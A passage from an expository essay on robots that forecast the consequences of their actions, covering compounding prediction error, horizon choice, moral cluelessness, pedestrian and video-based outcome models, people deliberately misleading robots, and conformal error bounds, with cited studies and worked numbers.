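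When *L* is below 1, the surroundings reduce small differences, as a handrail does by guiding people back to the same path. When *L* is 1, differences stay the same size, as when two people walk in parallel across an empty floor. When *L* is above 1, small differences grow. *Beyond Myopic World Models* describes this as the norm when robots handle objects. It also happens at the edge of a hole, where a centimetre can determine whether the woman's foot lands on the floor.

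One way to avoid this build-up is to train a model to predict the situation ten seconds ahead directly, without the steps in between. *Beyond Myopic World Models* notes that a distant outcome can be harder to learn than the next step, so direct prediction is better only if its own error grows more slowly.

### How fast errors grow in practice

Learned models show several of these patterns. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of learned model on simple simulated physics. One, MoSim, was accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell at longer horizons, probably because the object came to rest. Similarly, it may be easier to predict that a walker will end up at the exit than where she will be in three seconds.

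Forecasts of a real robot's fast movements can stop being useful very quickly. *BeJEPA* (2026) compared a model's predictions with recordings of a humanoid robot over 1.28 seconds. The error in the model's internal description of the robot grew at a roughly constant rate, but its predictions of the robot's position and heading stayed close to the recordings for only about 0.16 seconds.

Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, isolated the error that comes from repeated prediction. They gave models of a small drone either the true recent states or the models' own earlier predictions, and compared the errors. After 60 steps, or 3 s, a standard model's error was about 2.4 times as large with its own predictions as with the true states. For a model that predicted in a compressed internal representation, the ratio was about 1.4. Compounding therefore caused a large part of the standard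 model's error, but far less than the worst-case formula allows.

How a model is trained can determine whether it amplifies its own errors. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, compared two ways of training a simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator makes 50 predictions per second. With teacher forcing, the model always predicts the next state from a recorded one. With rollout training, it predicts eight steps in a row from its own outputs, so it also learns from situations that its own mistakes create.

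| Time ahead | Error with teacher forcing, as a multiple of error with rollout training |
|---|---|
| 0.02 s (1 step) | 0.90 |
| 0.48 s | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 2.0 |
| 7.4 s | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing is slightly better for one step and much worse after that. From the 29th step, just over half a second ahead, its predictions were worse than assuming that nothing would change. Singh also measured how a tiny error changes over time inside the simulator. It grew by about 84% per second in models trained on single steps and shrank by about 75% per second in models trained on 32 steps at a time.

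These results come from simulated recordings of one robot with one gait, and they don't explain why the simulator that the original developers released predicts well despite amplifying small errors. The reason may be that it learned from far more data. Even rollout training left a large error. Over 2 s, in which the robot travelled 1.5 m, the simulator trained this way misplaced it by 0.51 m, while assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave an error of 0.45 m.

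Good short-term predictions are therefore weak evidence of good long-term ones. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. On the longer planning task, the version with the largest one-step error did best by a wide margin, and the other two did worse than choosing actions at random. *WorldOracle* (2026) compared several models' predictions with the actions' real outcomes. The best model's score fell from 86.1 over the first 10 s to 63.4 over 120 s, and the others finished between 26.7 and 35.1. Among the others, the model that led up to 60 s no longer led by 70 s.

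Several methods reduce compounding error, but none eliminates it, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). One is to update predictions regularly with real observations, as Winfield's engine does every half second. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) studied the effect of such updates on a simulated wheeled robot that had to follow a path. They compared six methods of estimating the robot's position under 24 sensing conditions. In 18 of those conditions, the method that scored best on a 2 s prediction test without new landmark measurements was not the best for driving. When the test included those measurements, this mismatch occurred in only 5 conditions.

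Long-range errors generally matter little for steering if the robot keeps taking measurements, because it can correct its course at the next one. They matter more in a rescue, because when the robot decides whether to set off, it doesn't yet have the measurements that would correct its forecast, and if it waits for them it may arrive too late.

### Choosing a horizon

If the horizon is too short, the robot misses harms it could have prevented. Suppose the robot needs half a second to decide and four seconds to drive into the woman's path. With a horizon of three seconds, it would notice her danger too late to reach her. The horizon has to be at least as long as the slowest rescue the robot might need to make.

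Even then, a cut-off can favour actions that only postpone harm. Suppose the woman will fall after nine seconds if the robot stands still, and after eleven if it briefly gets in her way and she walks round it. With a ten-second horizon, standing still scores 10 and getting in her way scores 0, although she falls into the hole either way. The computer scientist Hans Berliner called this the horizon effect in chess programs, which would give up pieces to push an unavoidable loss beyond the last move they examined. Repeating the forecast every half second will eventually reveal the mistake, but by then it may be too late for the robot to rescue her.

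A very long horizon causes a different problem, even with a good model. Blum and colleagues note in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* that simulating further ahead raises the chance of finding a dangerous situation, and that a robot looking infinitely far ahead would almost certainly find one after every action. Suppose there is a 5% chance each second that another robot comes too close. An action then has a 40% chance of looking dangerous over 10 seconds and a 95% chance over a minute.

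Blum and colleagues say that such a robot would be effectively paralysed. The corridor robot's scoring could lead to something worse. If every action gets the same penalty for danger, the penalties don't change the ranking, so the robot drives towards its goal as if the engine had predicted no danger, protected only by its short-range obstacle avoidance.

Blum and colleagues balanced the two problems by giving each action its own horizon of 7.5 to 15 s. If the simulation of an action shows no danger, its horizon grows by 50% for the next cycle. If it does show danger, the horizon shrinks by 20% and the simulator runs the action again immediately.

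If an action leads to danger in 10 s and its horizon is 15 s, under this rule the robot cuts the horizon to 12 s, finds the danger again, cuts it to 9.6 s and finds nothing. If the robot repeats the cut until the danger disappears or the horizon reaches its minimum, as the description suggests, then only dangers within 7.5 s ever count against an action. That limit was probably enough for slow robots avoiding one another, but a robot that needed 8 s to reach the woman would keep dropping her fall from its forecast until it was too late to help.

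Blum and colleagues also suggest discounting, which gives a danger less weight the further away in time it is. With a discount of 10% per second, a certain fall in 10 s has a weighted harm of 3.5, which is less than the 4 for a bump, so the robot holds back. The weighted harm passes 4 when the fall is about 8.7 s away, and the robot then intervenes. This delay is sensible if the robot can still save her then. But the fall is just as harmful whether it is two or ten seconds away, and the discount rate does not account for how long a rescue takes.

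It is better to consider deadlines directly. In the table, *d* is again 0.01, and a warning works only if the woman hears it at least two seconds before she reaches the edge.

| Time until she reaches the edge | Largest error in her chance of falling | What the robot can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.18 | Warn her, or wait and bump her later |
| 4.5 s | 0.09 | Warn her, or set off now to bump her |
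| 2 s | 0.04 | Warn her |
| 0.5 s | 0.01 | Nothing |

The forecast is most accurate when it is too late to act on it. With between 10 s and 4.5 s left, however, the robot can wait for a better forecast and still have time for a bump. It need not wait to shout a warning, which does little harm. If a needless shout has a harm score of 0.2 and a shout always works, the threshold for shouting is only 0.02, so the robot should shout early, on a rough forecast, and keep the bump for later.

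### What happens after the horizon

Any horizon leaves out almost everything that an action will eventually cause. James Lenman (2000) argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* that this is a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their results. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler.

Lenman's argument also applies to ordinary acts. Small changes in people's timing affect which children they conceive, and those children affect who else is born. Bumping the woman near the hole, for example, delays her by a minute, which could change who exists in 200 years. The effects of an ordinary act can therefore spread for centuries, and we can foresee only a tiny part of them. Lenman concludes that we have hardly any idea which of our acts will have the best results, and that the foreseeable results give us at most a very weak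 reason to prefer one act over another.

J. J. C. Smart gave an older answer, that effects fade with time like ripples on a pond, but effects on who is born don't seem to fade. A better reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, because a bump is as likely to cause a future tyrant's birth as to prevent it. Lenman objects that ignorance doesn't entitle us to assign equal probabilities. He adds that even if it did, the foreseeable effects would seem as trivial beside the unknown ones as a dog's broken leg would when choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings.

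In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts this reply only for what she calls simple cluelessness, where we have no more reason to expect a particular distant effect from one act than from the other. Equal probabilities are then reasonable, and the unknown effects drop out of the comparison. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a donation to an effective charity. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, for instance, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad.

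Suppose a rescue prevents 6 units of harm in the next ten seconds, and its later effects are equally likely to be good or bad, with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. If those effects follow a normal distribution, the rescue turns out best overall only about 50.2% of the time, so Lenman is right that we can't know whether it was the best act. But the later effects cancel in expectation, which leaves an expected benefit of 6 units, and the robot has no evidence against the rescue. The robot should therefore still make the rescue under the prospective standard, which judges a choice by the evidence.

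Joanna Burch-Brown (2014) makes a related statistical reply in *Clues for Consequentialists*, arguing that we can have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better results even when we can't trace the results of each act. In the example, 75,000 independent rescues would have about a 95% chance of doing more good than harm in total. Tyler Cowen (2006) replies in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that Lenman relies on cases where the foreseeable benefit is very small, and that large and fairly certain benefits are a much better guide.

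None of these replies resolves complex cluelessness. Greaves considers representing our uncertainty by a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but then one act can come out better than another under some of them and worse under others. The problem affects any theory that gives consequences some weight, so rejecting consequentialism doesn't avoid it.

Simple cluelessness is harmless for a robot that looks ten seconds ahead. Unforeseeable effects have the same expected value for every action, so leaving them out doesn't change how the actions rank. The robot's scores also account for some consequences beyond those ten seconds. The designers gave a fall a score of 10 because of the months of pain or the death that can follow it, so the score already includes a rough forecast of those consequences.

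Cluelessness is no reason to ignore the two remaining kinds of later effect. Some effects are foreseeable but slow. If the robot parks in front of a fire exit, the harm may come twenty minutes later, so a ten-second horizon would miss it. Others come from having many such robots. People who expect a robot to stop them may walk less carefully, or they may learn where the hazards are and walk more carefully. This looks like complex cluelessness, though evidence about how people behave could reduce it. A longer simulation before each bump wouldn't help, so the people who decide whether to deploy the robots have to consider these effects.

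### How much a robot can compute

A longer horizon also takes more computation. Carson Reynolds compared how much computation different ethical theories require in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005). If a robot can take *n* actions at each step, it has *n*<sup>*l*</sup> sequences to evaluate when it examines every sequence of *l* steps. With the four actions near the hole, that is 16 sequences for two steps and about a trillion for 20. Checking each action once against a list of duties takes far less computation, so Reynolds suggests that duty-based evaluation may remain feasible where outcome-based evaluation does not.

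That comparison assumes that the outcome-based robot searches every sequence and that the duties need no forecast. Duties like Asimov's, which forbid allowing harm, do need a forecast. Searching every sequence is often unnecessary, because many sequences lead to the same situation, which a planner can evaluate once. Dividing the e-pucks' arena into 10 cm squares gives 396 squares, or about 157,000 ways to place the robot and the woman. If only their positions matter, working backwards from the last step takes about 12.5 million evaluations for four actions and 20 steps.

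The work then grows in proportion to the horizon, but still exponentially with the number of people. With three more people in the arena, there are about 10<sup>13</sup> possible arrangements. The method also assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant. For robots that can't, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, so almost certainly no fast method works in every case.

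In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Miles Brundage (2014) argues more broadly that nobody can guarantee that a machine will behave ethically in every situation, because computing power and knowledge are limited, the world is complex, and there are disagreements within ethics. His argument is plausible but not a formal proof.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024), Jakob Stenseke translates problems from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics into computational ones. He finds that most of them are intractable, meaning that the time needed for an exact solution grows too fast as the problem gets larger. Such results generally concern the hardest cases and depend on standard but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP. They don't show that a robot choosing between four actions near one hole faces a hard problem, or that it can't find a good action when finding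 the best one would take too long.

Estimating the risk of a single fixed plan is much easier than finding the best plan. The robot can simulate the plan many times with random variations and count the falls. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows that 738 runs are enough to estimate the model's probability of a fall to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however complicated the situation is. At 10 s per run, that is 7,380 s of simulated time, about 25 times what the e-puck engine could simulate in one cycle. Runs of 60 s would need six times as much. Faster computers can do this, but extra runs only bring the estimate closer to the model's probability, which may be far from the true probability.

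## Predicting people, and outcome models learned from data

People are a large source of error in such forecasts, because their next movement depends on what they notice and decide. The simplest model ignores this and assumes that a person keeps her speed and direction unless something blocks her way, which is usually nearly accurate over half a second. Winfield calls this a ballistic model, and his robots used it for everyone around them.

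Some planners still use it because it is simple and takes little computing time. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) uses it to predict the motion of pedestrians who walk in a straight line. The paper notes that learned predictors could do better when people turn abruptly or move in groups, but would be more complex and take more computing time.

Near the hole, the ballistic model predicts with certainty that everyone walking towards the edge will fall, including people who have seen the hole and are about to stop, so a robot that trusted the model would bump all of them.

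### Two robots that predict each other

In Winfield's corridor experiment, only one robot had a consequence engine. In the pedestrian experiment, his group sent two robots with engines towards each other, and each predicted the other's path by assuming it would keep its current speed and heading. They passed without difficulty in four of five runs. Normally one robot predicted a collision and turned first, and the other could then respond to its new heading.

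In the remaining run, both robots turned at the same moment, into each other's path. Each had wrongly predicted that the other would go straight on. They did the "dance" that two people sometimes do when they meet on a pavement, and then passed safely.

One dance in five runs is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 72%. Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) gives a later estimate of between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10 simulated trials. It also shows a dance that lasted until each robot's fifth turn. Winfield's group did not yet know what ended the dances. A plausible cause is small differences in position and timing, which would sooner or later let one robot turn first.

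A better model of the other robot may not solve the problem. Winfield describes a version in which a robot runs its whole consequence engine on the other's behalf, modelling the other exactly as it models itself. If each robot predicts that the other will foresee the collision and turn aside, neither turns and they meet head-on. If each predicts that too, both turn again. Because the robots are identical, an extra level of reasoning changes both decisions at once. A convention such as "always pass on the left" solves the problem without any prediction, if both sides follow it.

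People are also hard to predict because their reactions depend on what they expect the robot to do. Winfield points out that a care robot may have a model of the elderly woman it looks after while she has no model of it, or a wrong one. As a thought experiment, he proposes a robot that can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" by simulating the situation and describing the result.

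### Forecasts that change what people do

A robot's forecast affects its action, and the action affects the people in the forecast, so a model of a person should take the robot's action as an input. The ballistic model does this only when the robot is in the person's way, but real people react earlier.

These reactions can determine whether a rescue is worthwhile. Suppose 60% of people look up when the robot sets off towards them, notice the hole and stop before contact. If the robot bumps the rest, the expected harm of setting off is 1.6, so the threshold probability drops from 0.4 to 0.16. Now suppose that nobody notices the hole and 20% of people are so startled that they step back into it. The expected harm rises to 5.2 and the threshold to 0.52.

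People react to the robot, so it can't finish predicting their movements before planning its own. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) presents a method that alternates between planning the robot's path and estimating how uncertain people's movements are, given that path.

The feedback can also make a bad model look good. If a robot predicts that people will get out of its way, it drives at them, they move, and its records show an accurate forecast. *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), a study of robots moving through crowds, compared several planners and found that one made the simulated people run away from the robot or avoid it. Measuring prediction error can't detect this problem, because the error doesn't depend on why people moved.

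### How learned path predictors work

Most path predictors developed recently are neural networks that learn from recorded movements. *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios* (Wei and Wang, 2024) describes a typical design. One part of the network summarises how each road user has moved. A second relates road users to one another and to the map. A third estimates how likely each road user is to turn left, go straight or turn right, and to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The network then produces several possible futures, each with a probability and a path for every road user.

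During training, the network predicts the next few seconds of recorded scenes, and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce the error. Wei and Wang count only the error of the predicted future closest to what happened. If every predicted future had to match the recording, they would all move towards an average, and averaging a left turn and a right turn can produce a path straight into a wall.

After five passes through the data, Wei and Wang also penalise predicted paths that carry a high risk of harm. This makes sense for the car's own path, but the network predicts everyone's paths together, so the penalty could also train it to predict that other people will avoid collisions more reliably than they do. Their results don't show such a problem. In accident scenes, their network's error was at least 26.5% lower than the error of the models they compared it with. However, an average error over a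 whole path could still hide overly optimistic predictions for its last second.

The usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the predicted and actual positions:

ADE = (1/*T*) Σ √((*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x̂*<sub>t</sub>)² + (*y*<sub>t</sub> − *ŷ*<sub>t</sub>)²)

Here *T* is the number of time steps, (*x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>t</sub>) is the actual position at step *t*, and (*x̂*<sub>t</sub>, *ŷ*<sub>t</sub>) is the predicted position. The final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last step.

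A low ADE can go with a fatal mistake. Suppose the woman walks for ten seconds at 1.4 m per second and steps into the hole in the last half second. One forecast puts her 30 cm too far to the left throughout but still has her falling in. Another matches her path exactly until the last half second, when it predicts that she will stop. The first has an ADE of 30 cm. The second is wrong by 70 cm at one step out of 20, so its ADE is 3.5 cm, although it is the forecast that would let her fall. (FDE would favour the first forecast here, but only because the mistake comes at the end.)

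Predictors that give several possible paths are usually scored on whichever of six paths is closest to the one the person took, regardless of the probability assigned to it. If a predictor gives a 5% probability to the path into the hole and the woman takes that path, its best-of-six error can be zero, even though a robot that acts only above a 40% threshold would have stood still.

### Whether a lower error means better driving

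Researchers have tested this mostly with driverless cars. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) paired eight predictors with two planners in simulated traffic, using 50 scenarios per predictor, and scored the driving on a combination of safety, speed and smoothness. A predictor's error on recorded scenes had no significant relationship with how well the car drove. With the more advanced planner, larger errors even tended to go with better driving.

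Tran and colleagues then measured the error while the car was driving and other road users were reacting to it. This error correlated strongly with the driving score. They call the difference between the recorded and the live situation the dynamics gap, and report that it accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with one planner and 70.3% with the other.

Those percentages aren't shares of a whole, since the simpler planner's total reaches 147% when the same calculation includes another 70% for counting the best of several predicted paths. Bad driving may also partly cause the poor predictions, because a car that drives badly can get into confused situations where other people are harder to predict. But the basic point is convincing. A recording shows how people responded to what the car did, so it can't test a forecast of how they would respond if the car did something else.

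Tran and colleagues also found that slow predictions made the car drive worse. The table shows driving scores with the more sophisticated planner, first in real time and then with 30 times as much computing time.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
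| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a larger network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Social KNN (looks up similar past scenes) | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.677 |

In real time, assuming that everyone keeps a constant velocity worked better than every learned predictor. Computers have become faster since 2023, but a consequence engine needs a separate forecast for each candidate action, which multiplies the computing time. At 0.024 s per forecast, 30 actions take 0.72 s, which is longer than Winfield's whole half-second cycle.

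In *Closing the Loop* (2025), Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues studied newer predictors in 50 scenes chosen because the car had to interact with somebody. They compared a single-path planner, which uses only the most probable path for each road user, with a contingency planner, which prepares for several possible paths. The contingency planner's plans all begin the same way so that the car can postpone its decision. The errors below are best-of-six ADEs measured during the simulated drives.

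| Predictor | Error | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Simple rules of motion | 2.93 m with one path, 1.52 m with six | 18% | 4% |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher error, but it had the best overall driving score of any real predictor with the contingency planner. In 50 scenes, though, collision rates of 2% and 8% differ by only three collisions. The choice of planner had a clearer effect. Averaged over the seven real predictors, the collision rate fell from 14% with the single-path planner to about 5% with the contingency planner, but the car also drove about 12% more slowly. With the single-path planner, six collisions happened even with a perfect forecast, so prediction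 error can't have caused them.

Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the other road users from recordings, so nobody reacted to the car. This makes the predictors easier to compare, but it leaves out the effect that Tran and colleagues found most important. The two studies' results also differ on forecasts that change from moment to moment. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between these changes and driving performance, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues found that they led to jerky driving with the single-path planner. Such forecasts would probably also cause problems for a consequence engine that already switches back and forth between two rescues.

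*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 9,059 scenarios, reports that lower prediction error went with slightly worse driving for all three predictors tested, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. The correlations appear to compare different scenarios with the same predictor, so they don't necessarily mean that accurate forecasts are harmful. Some scenarios may be both easy to predict and slow to drive through. In a traffic jam, for example, nobody moves far, so displacement errors are small, but the car makes poor progress.

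Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards accuracy in simple situations and a wide spread of predicted paths in critical ones. The score correlated weakly with driving performance, with coefficients between 0.18 and 0.27. Rewarding spread makes sense when a planner must account for every possible movement, but a robot that chooses by expected harm also needs an accurate probability for each movement.

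Similar problems arise when researchers score the path a car plans for itself. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores for planned paths with published results from simulated driving. Displacement from a human driver's path had no significant rank correlation with simulated driving performance across seven systems (−0.36). A score that checked whether the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

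The system with the best safety scores of those eight came only fifth in the driving test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The findings of any study of "better driving" therefore depend on how the researchers weigh caution against progress. A robot meant mainly to prevent harm may need different weights.

Learned systems can still perform worse than hand-written rules in dangerous situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a comparison over 28 kinds of safety-critical events in which the best of 20 learned driving systems succeeded 62% of the time and a rule-based planner 81%.

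There is less evidence about robots moving among pedestrians, but it supports the same conclusion. In *SICNav-Diffusion*, the predictor that gave the best crowd navigation did not consistently have the lowest prediction error. It predicted everyone's movements jointly, which the paper suggests is important in crowds. For the robot near the hole, the most useful way to compare two predictors is by how much harm results when the robot acts on each one's predictions.

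### Outcome models learned from video

A path predictor estimates where people will move on a map. It can't predict that a cup will spill or that closing a laptop will crush the scissors lying on it. Models that generate video can attempt such predictions because they learn from recordings of objects as well as people.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built such an outcome model at Google DeepMind, starting from Veo 2, a system that generates video from text. Veo 2 learned by removing noise from compressed versions of real videos, and it generates a new video by starting with random noise and removing the noise step by step.

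This system couldn't yet predict the effects of a particular robot movement, so the researchers trained it further on recordings of robots handling objects. In each example, the model received an image of the scene and the robot's poses over the next few moments, and had to generate the images that followed. It learned which changes in the picture go with which movements. It can now generate different futures from the same starting image when given different sequences of poses, as an outcome model must.

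The researchers used the video model to test policies, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The policy receives starting images from four cameras and chooses movements for the next second. The video model then generates what the cameras would show, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movements. This continues for eight seconds, and then a person judges whether the robot completed the task.

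The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The full study included more than 1,600 trials with real robots. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones but were too low.

The researchers also edited the starting image to change the background, add a small or large toy, or replace the object to be moved, and recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that replacing the object would lower the success rate most and adding toys would lower it least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it was based on only four kinds of change.

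These results are encouraging for choosing between policies, but an ethical robot, such as the one near the hole, needs reliable predictions for the single scene in which it has to act. A success rate averages over many scenes, so errors in individual scenes can cancel out.

The low success rates would also matter. Suppose a bump prevents 80% of falls, but the model predicts 50%. The robot should bump the woman if her chance of falling is above 50%, but it would calculate a threshold of 80%. It would stand still when her chance was between the two, although bumping her would do less expected harm.

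The model also makes physical mistakes that a hand-written simulator wouldn't make. Choromanski and colleagues report that it has difficulty with contact, especially between the robot and small objects. In one generated video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. If a person appeared or vanished like this, the robot could try to rescue someone who isn't there or ignore someone in danger. The videos last eight seconds, two seconds less than the e-pucks' horizon.

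A generated video can look realistic and still be physically wrong, so a test of physical understanding has to compare the model's prediction with what really happens after the same action. The *WorldOracle* scores discussed earlier came from such a comparison and differed greatly between models.

### Recognising physical danger

Someone still has to decide which predicted events count as harm. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could help because they have learned about ordinary dangers from text and pictures. Choromanski and colleagues describe the main benchmark for this ability, ASIMOV, which draws its scenarios from real scenes and hospital injury reports. Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, adds videos and questions about physical limits. Researchers have used these benchmarks to evaluate the reasoning models in the Gemini Robotics family.

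As Choromanski and colleagues point out, such benchmarks aren't interactive. The model receives text, an image or a video and gives an answer, but it doesn't control a robot and then deal with the results. A high score can show that the model recognises a danger it is shown, but not that a robot using the model will foresee a danger that its own next movement creates.

The share of dangerous scenes also matters here, as it did with the alarm near the hole, because a model that labels every scene dangerous would score well on a collection made up mostly of accidents.

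Choromanski and colleagues tested policies interactively by searching for unsafe behaviour inside their video model. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as to pick up "the bottle" when there were several and at least one was unsafe. Another AI model kept only the scenes where determining what was safe required both the picture and the request.

In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the robot touched the hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

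This is a useful way to discover problems without endangering anyone. However, the researchers report examples rather than rates, so we can't tell from the successful recreations how many dangers the video model missed or how often it predicted a danger that would not have occurred.

### People who mislead the robot

A person who knows how a robot forecasts can also mislead it on purpose, and the ballistic model makes this especially easy. At 1.4 m per second, a ten-second forecast extends 14 m ahead, so a 5° change in the person's direction moves the predicted end point by 1.2 m, twice the width of the hole in Winfield's experiments. A slight turn can therefore change the forecast from safety to a certain fall.

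With a learned predictor, it is less obvious which movement will cause the largest error. But someone with a copy of the network could test thousands of movements on a computer and then walk the one that produced the largest error. The movement must be physically possible and keep causing errors as the robot takes new measurements.

Fresh measurements give only limited protection against people who try to fool the robot. In the previous section's example, the robot has to set off 4.5 s before the woman reaches the edge, when at walking speed she is still 6.3 m away. She can pretend to head for the hole, wait for the robot to leave its task and then turn aside safely. A robot that needed only two seconds could wait until she was 2.8 m away, so a faster robot is harder to fool as well as better at rescues.

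People can exploit a robot that always yields without understanding its predictor. For example, a person can stop a delivery robot by standing in front of it. Exploiting a robot that always rescues is worse, because one person can draw it away from somebody in real danger. People may also grow less careful around such robots, and a predictor trained on recordings of more cautious people would then be out of date.

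Even a few pranksters can make a good alarm useless. Without pranksters, the 95% accurate alarm, used where 5% of people would fall, gives 475 real alarms and 475 false ones per 10,000 people. Half of its alarms are real, which is above the 40% threshold.

Now suppose that 500 of the 9,500 people who aren't in danger set off the alarm on purpose. There are then 950 false alarms and only a third of all alarms are real, so the robot should stop acting on them. This assumes that bumping a prankster is as bad as bumping anyone else. If bumping a prankster counts as no harm, the total harm is about 0.40 per person when the robot acts on every alarm and 0.50 when it never intervenes. The right policy therefore depends on a moral judgement about pranksters as well as on the forecast.

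The robot in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* sometimes delays moving forward to stay safe, and the paper proposes giving less weight to people when the robot has no low-cost path left. The paper is about ordinary crowds, but this change could also free a robot that somebody has trapped by blocking its way. It would make the robot less careful in a dense crowd, though, and people could learn to surround the robot to make it push through.

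Preparing for several futures is a safer defence. If the robot considers that a person approaching the hole may still turn away, a feint has less influence on its choice. This approach can also help with ordinary forecast errors, and the contingency planner studied by Bouzidi and colleagues reduced collisions from 14% to about 5%. Nobody in those scenes was trying to deceive the car, so the benefit against a deliberate attack could be much smaller.

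The robot can also respond to an alarm with something less harmful than a bump, such as a shout. Suppose each shout has a harm score of 0.2, and shouting at everyone who sets off the alarm stops 80% of the people who would otherwise fall. With the 500 pranksters present, total harm is about 0.15 per person, compared with 0.50 if the robot never intervenes and about 0.60 if it bumps everyone who sets off the alarm (counting harm to pranksters fully).

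But 95 people who set off the alarm still fall because the shout doesn't stop them. If the 500 pranksters also ignore the shout, only 16% of the people still heading for the hole are in real danger, so the robot should not bump them. Without the pranksters, it could have bumped those 95 people and saved them.

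## Bounding the error while the robot acts

A robot can act safely on an inexact forecast if it knows how wrong the forecast could be. Suppose its outcome model misplaces at most 1% of the probability in each half second. Over ten seconds, its forecast of the woman's chance of falling is off by at most 0.18. The threshold for bumping her is 0.4, so a forecast above 0.58 justifies a bump and one below 0.22 justifies standing still. If the forecast is between 0.22 and 0.58, the robot can't settle the choice from it and needs a fallback. If she is 4.5 s from the edge, the error is at most 0.09 and the undecided range shrinks to 0.31 to 0.49.

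The 1% is the weak point because a designer can't measure it directly. Doing so would require knowing the true probabilities of a person's next step, and the designer can only observe which step the person takes. Four methods start instead from something a designer can measure or is willing to assume.

| Method | Input | Output | Guarantee | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Past forecast errors | A region round the forecast | The region contains the outcome in a chosen share of cases | New cases differ from past ones |
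| Worst-case methods | Limits on what can happen | Every outcome within the limits | A plan that is safe for all of them is safe | Somebody exceeds the limits |
| Online confidence | A model of a person and her latest movements | A forecast that spreads out when she departs from the model | Only as good as the model's probabilities | She departs from the model too late |
| Bayesian harm bounds | Several candidate models with starting weights | The highest chance of harm that a plausible model gives | The true chance is no higher, with a chosen probability | No candidate is true |

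### Ranking past errors

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a region round a new forecast. Suppose the robot has watched 199 people cross a room. For each of them, it recorded the distance between where it expected her to be after three seconds and where she was. It ranks these *n* = 199 errors from smallest to largest. To get a region that misses at most a share *a* of cases, it takes the error with rank

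⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *a* = 0.05, this is the 190th error. If that error is 60 cm, the robot draws a circle with a radius of 60 cm round its next forecast.

The method assumes that the new walk is comparable with the old ones, so that its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The chance that it is among the 190 smallest is then at least 190 in 200, or 95%. The errors needn't follow a bell curve. The method works for any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands, though a poor predictor produces a larger circle.

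Guaranteeing a low failure rate requires a lot of data. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a usable rank only if *n* is at least 9,999. With 5,000 past walks, the rank is 5,001, but there are only 5,000 errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, treat the missing error as infinite, so the region covers the whole room and gives the robot no information. With exactly 9,999 walks, the radius is the largest recorded error, which a single outlier can determine.

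So far, the region covers a single moment. To cover *T* moments, Lindemann and colleagues divide the allowed failure rate by *T*. This works even if the misses are related, because the chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With 20 half-second steps and a total failure rate of 5%, each step may fail 0.25% of the time, which requires at least 399 past walks. Lowering the total failure rate to 1 in 10,000 requires at least 199,999.

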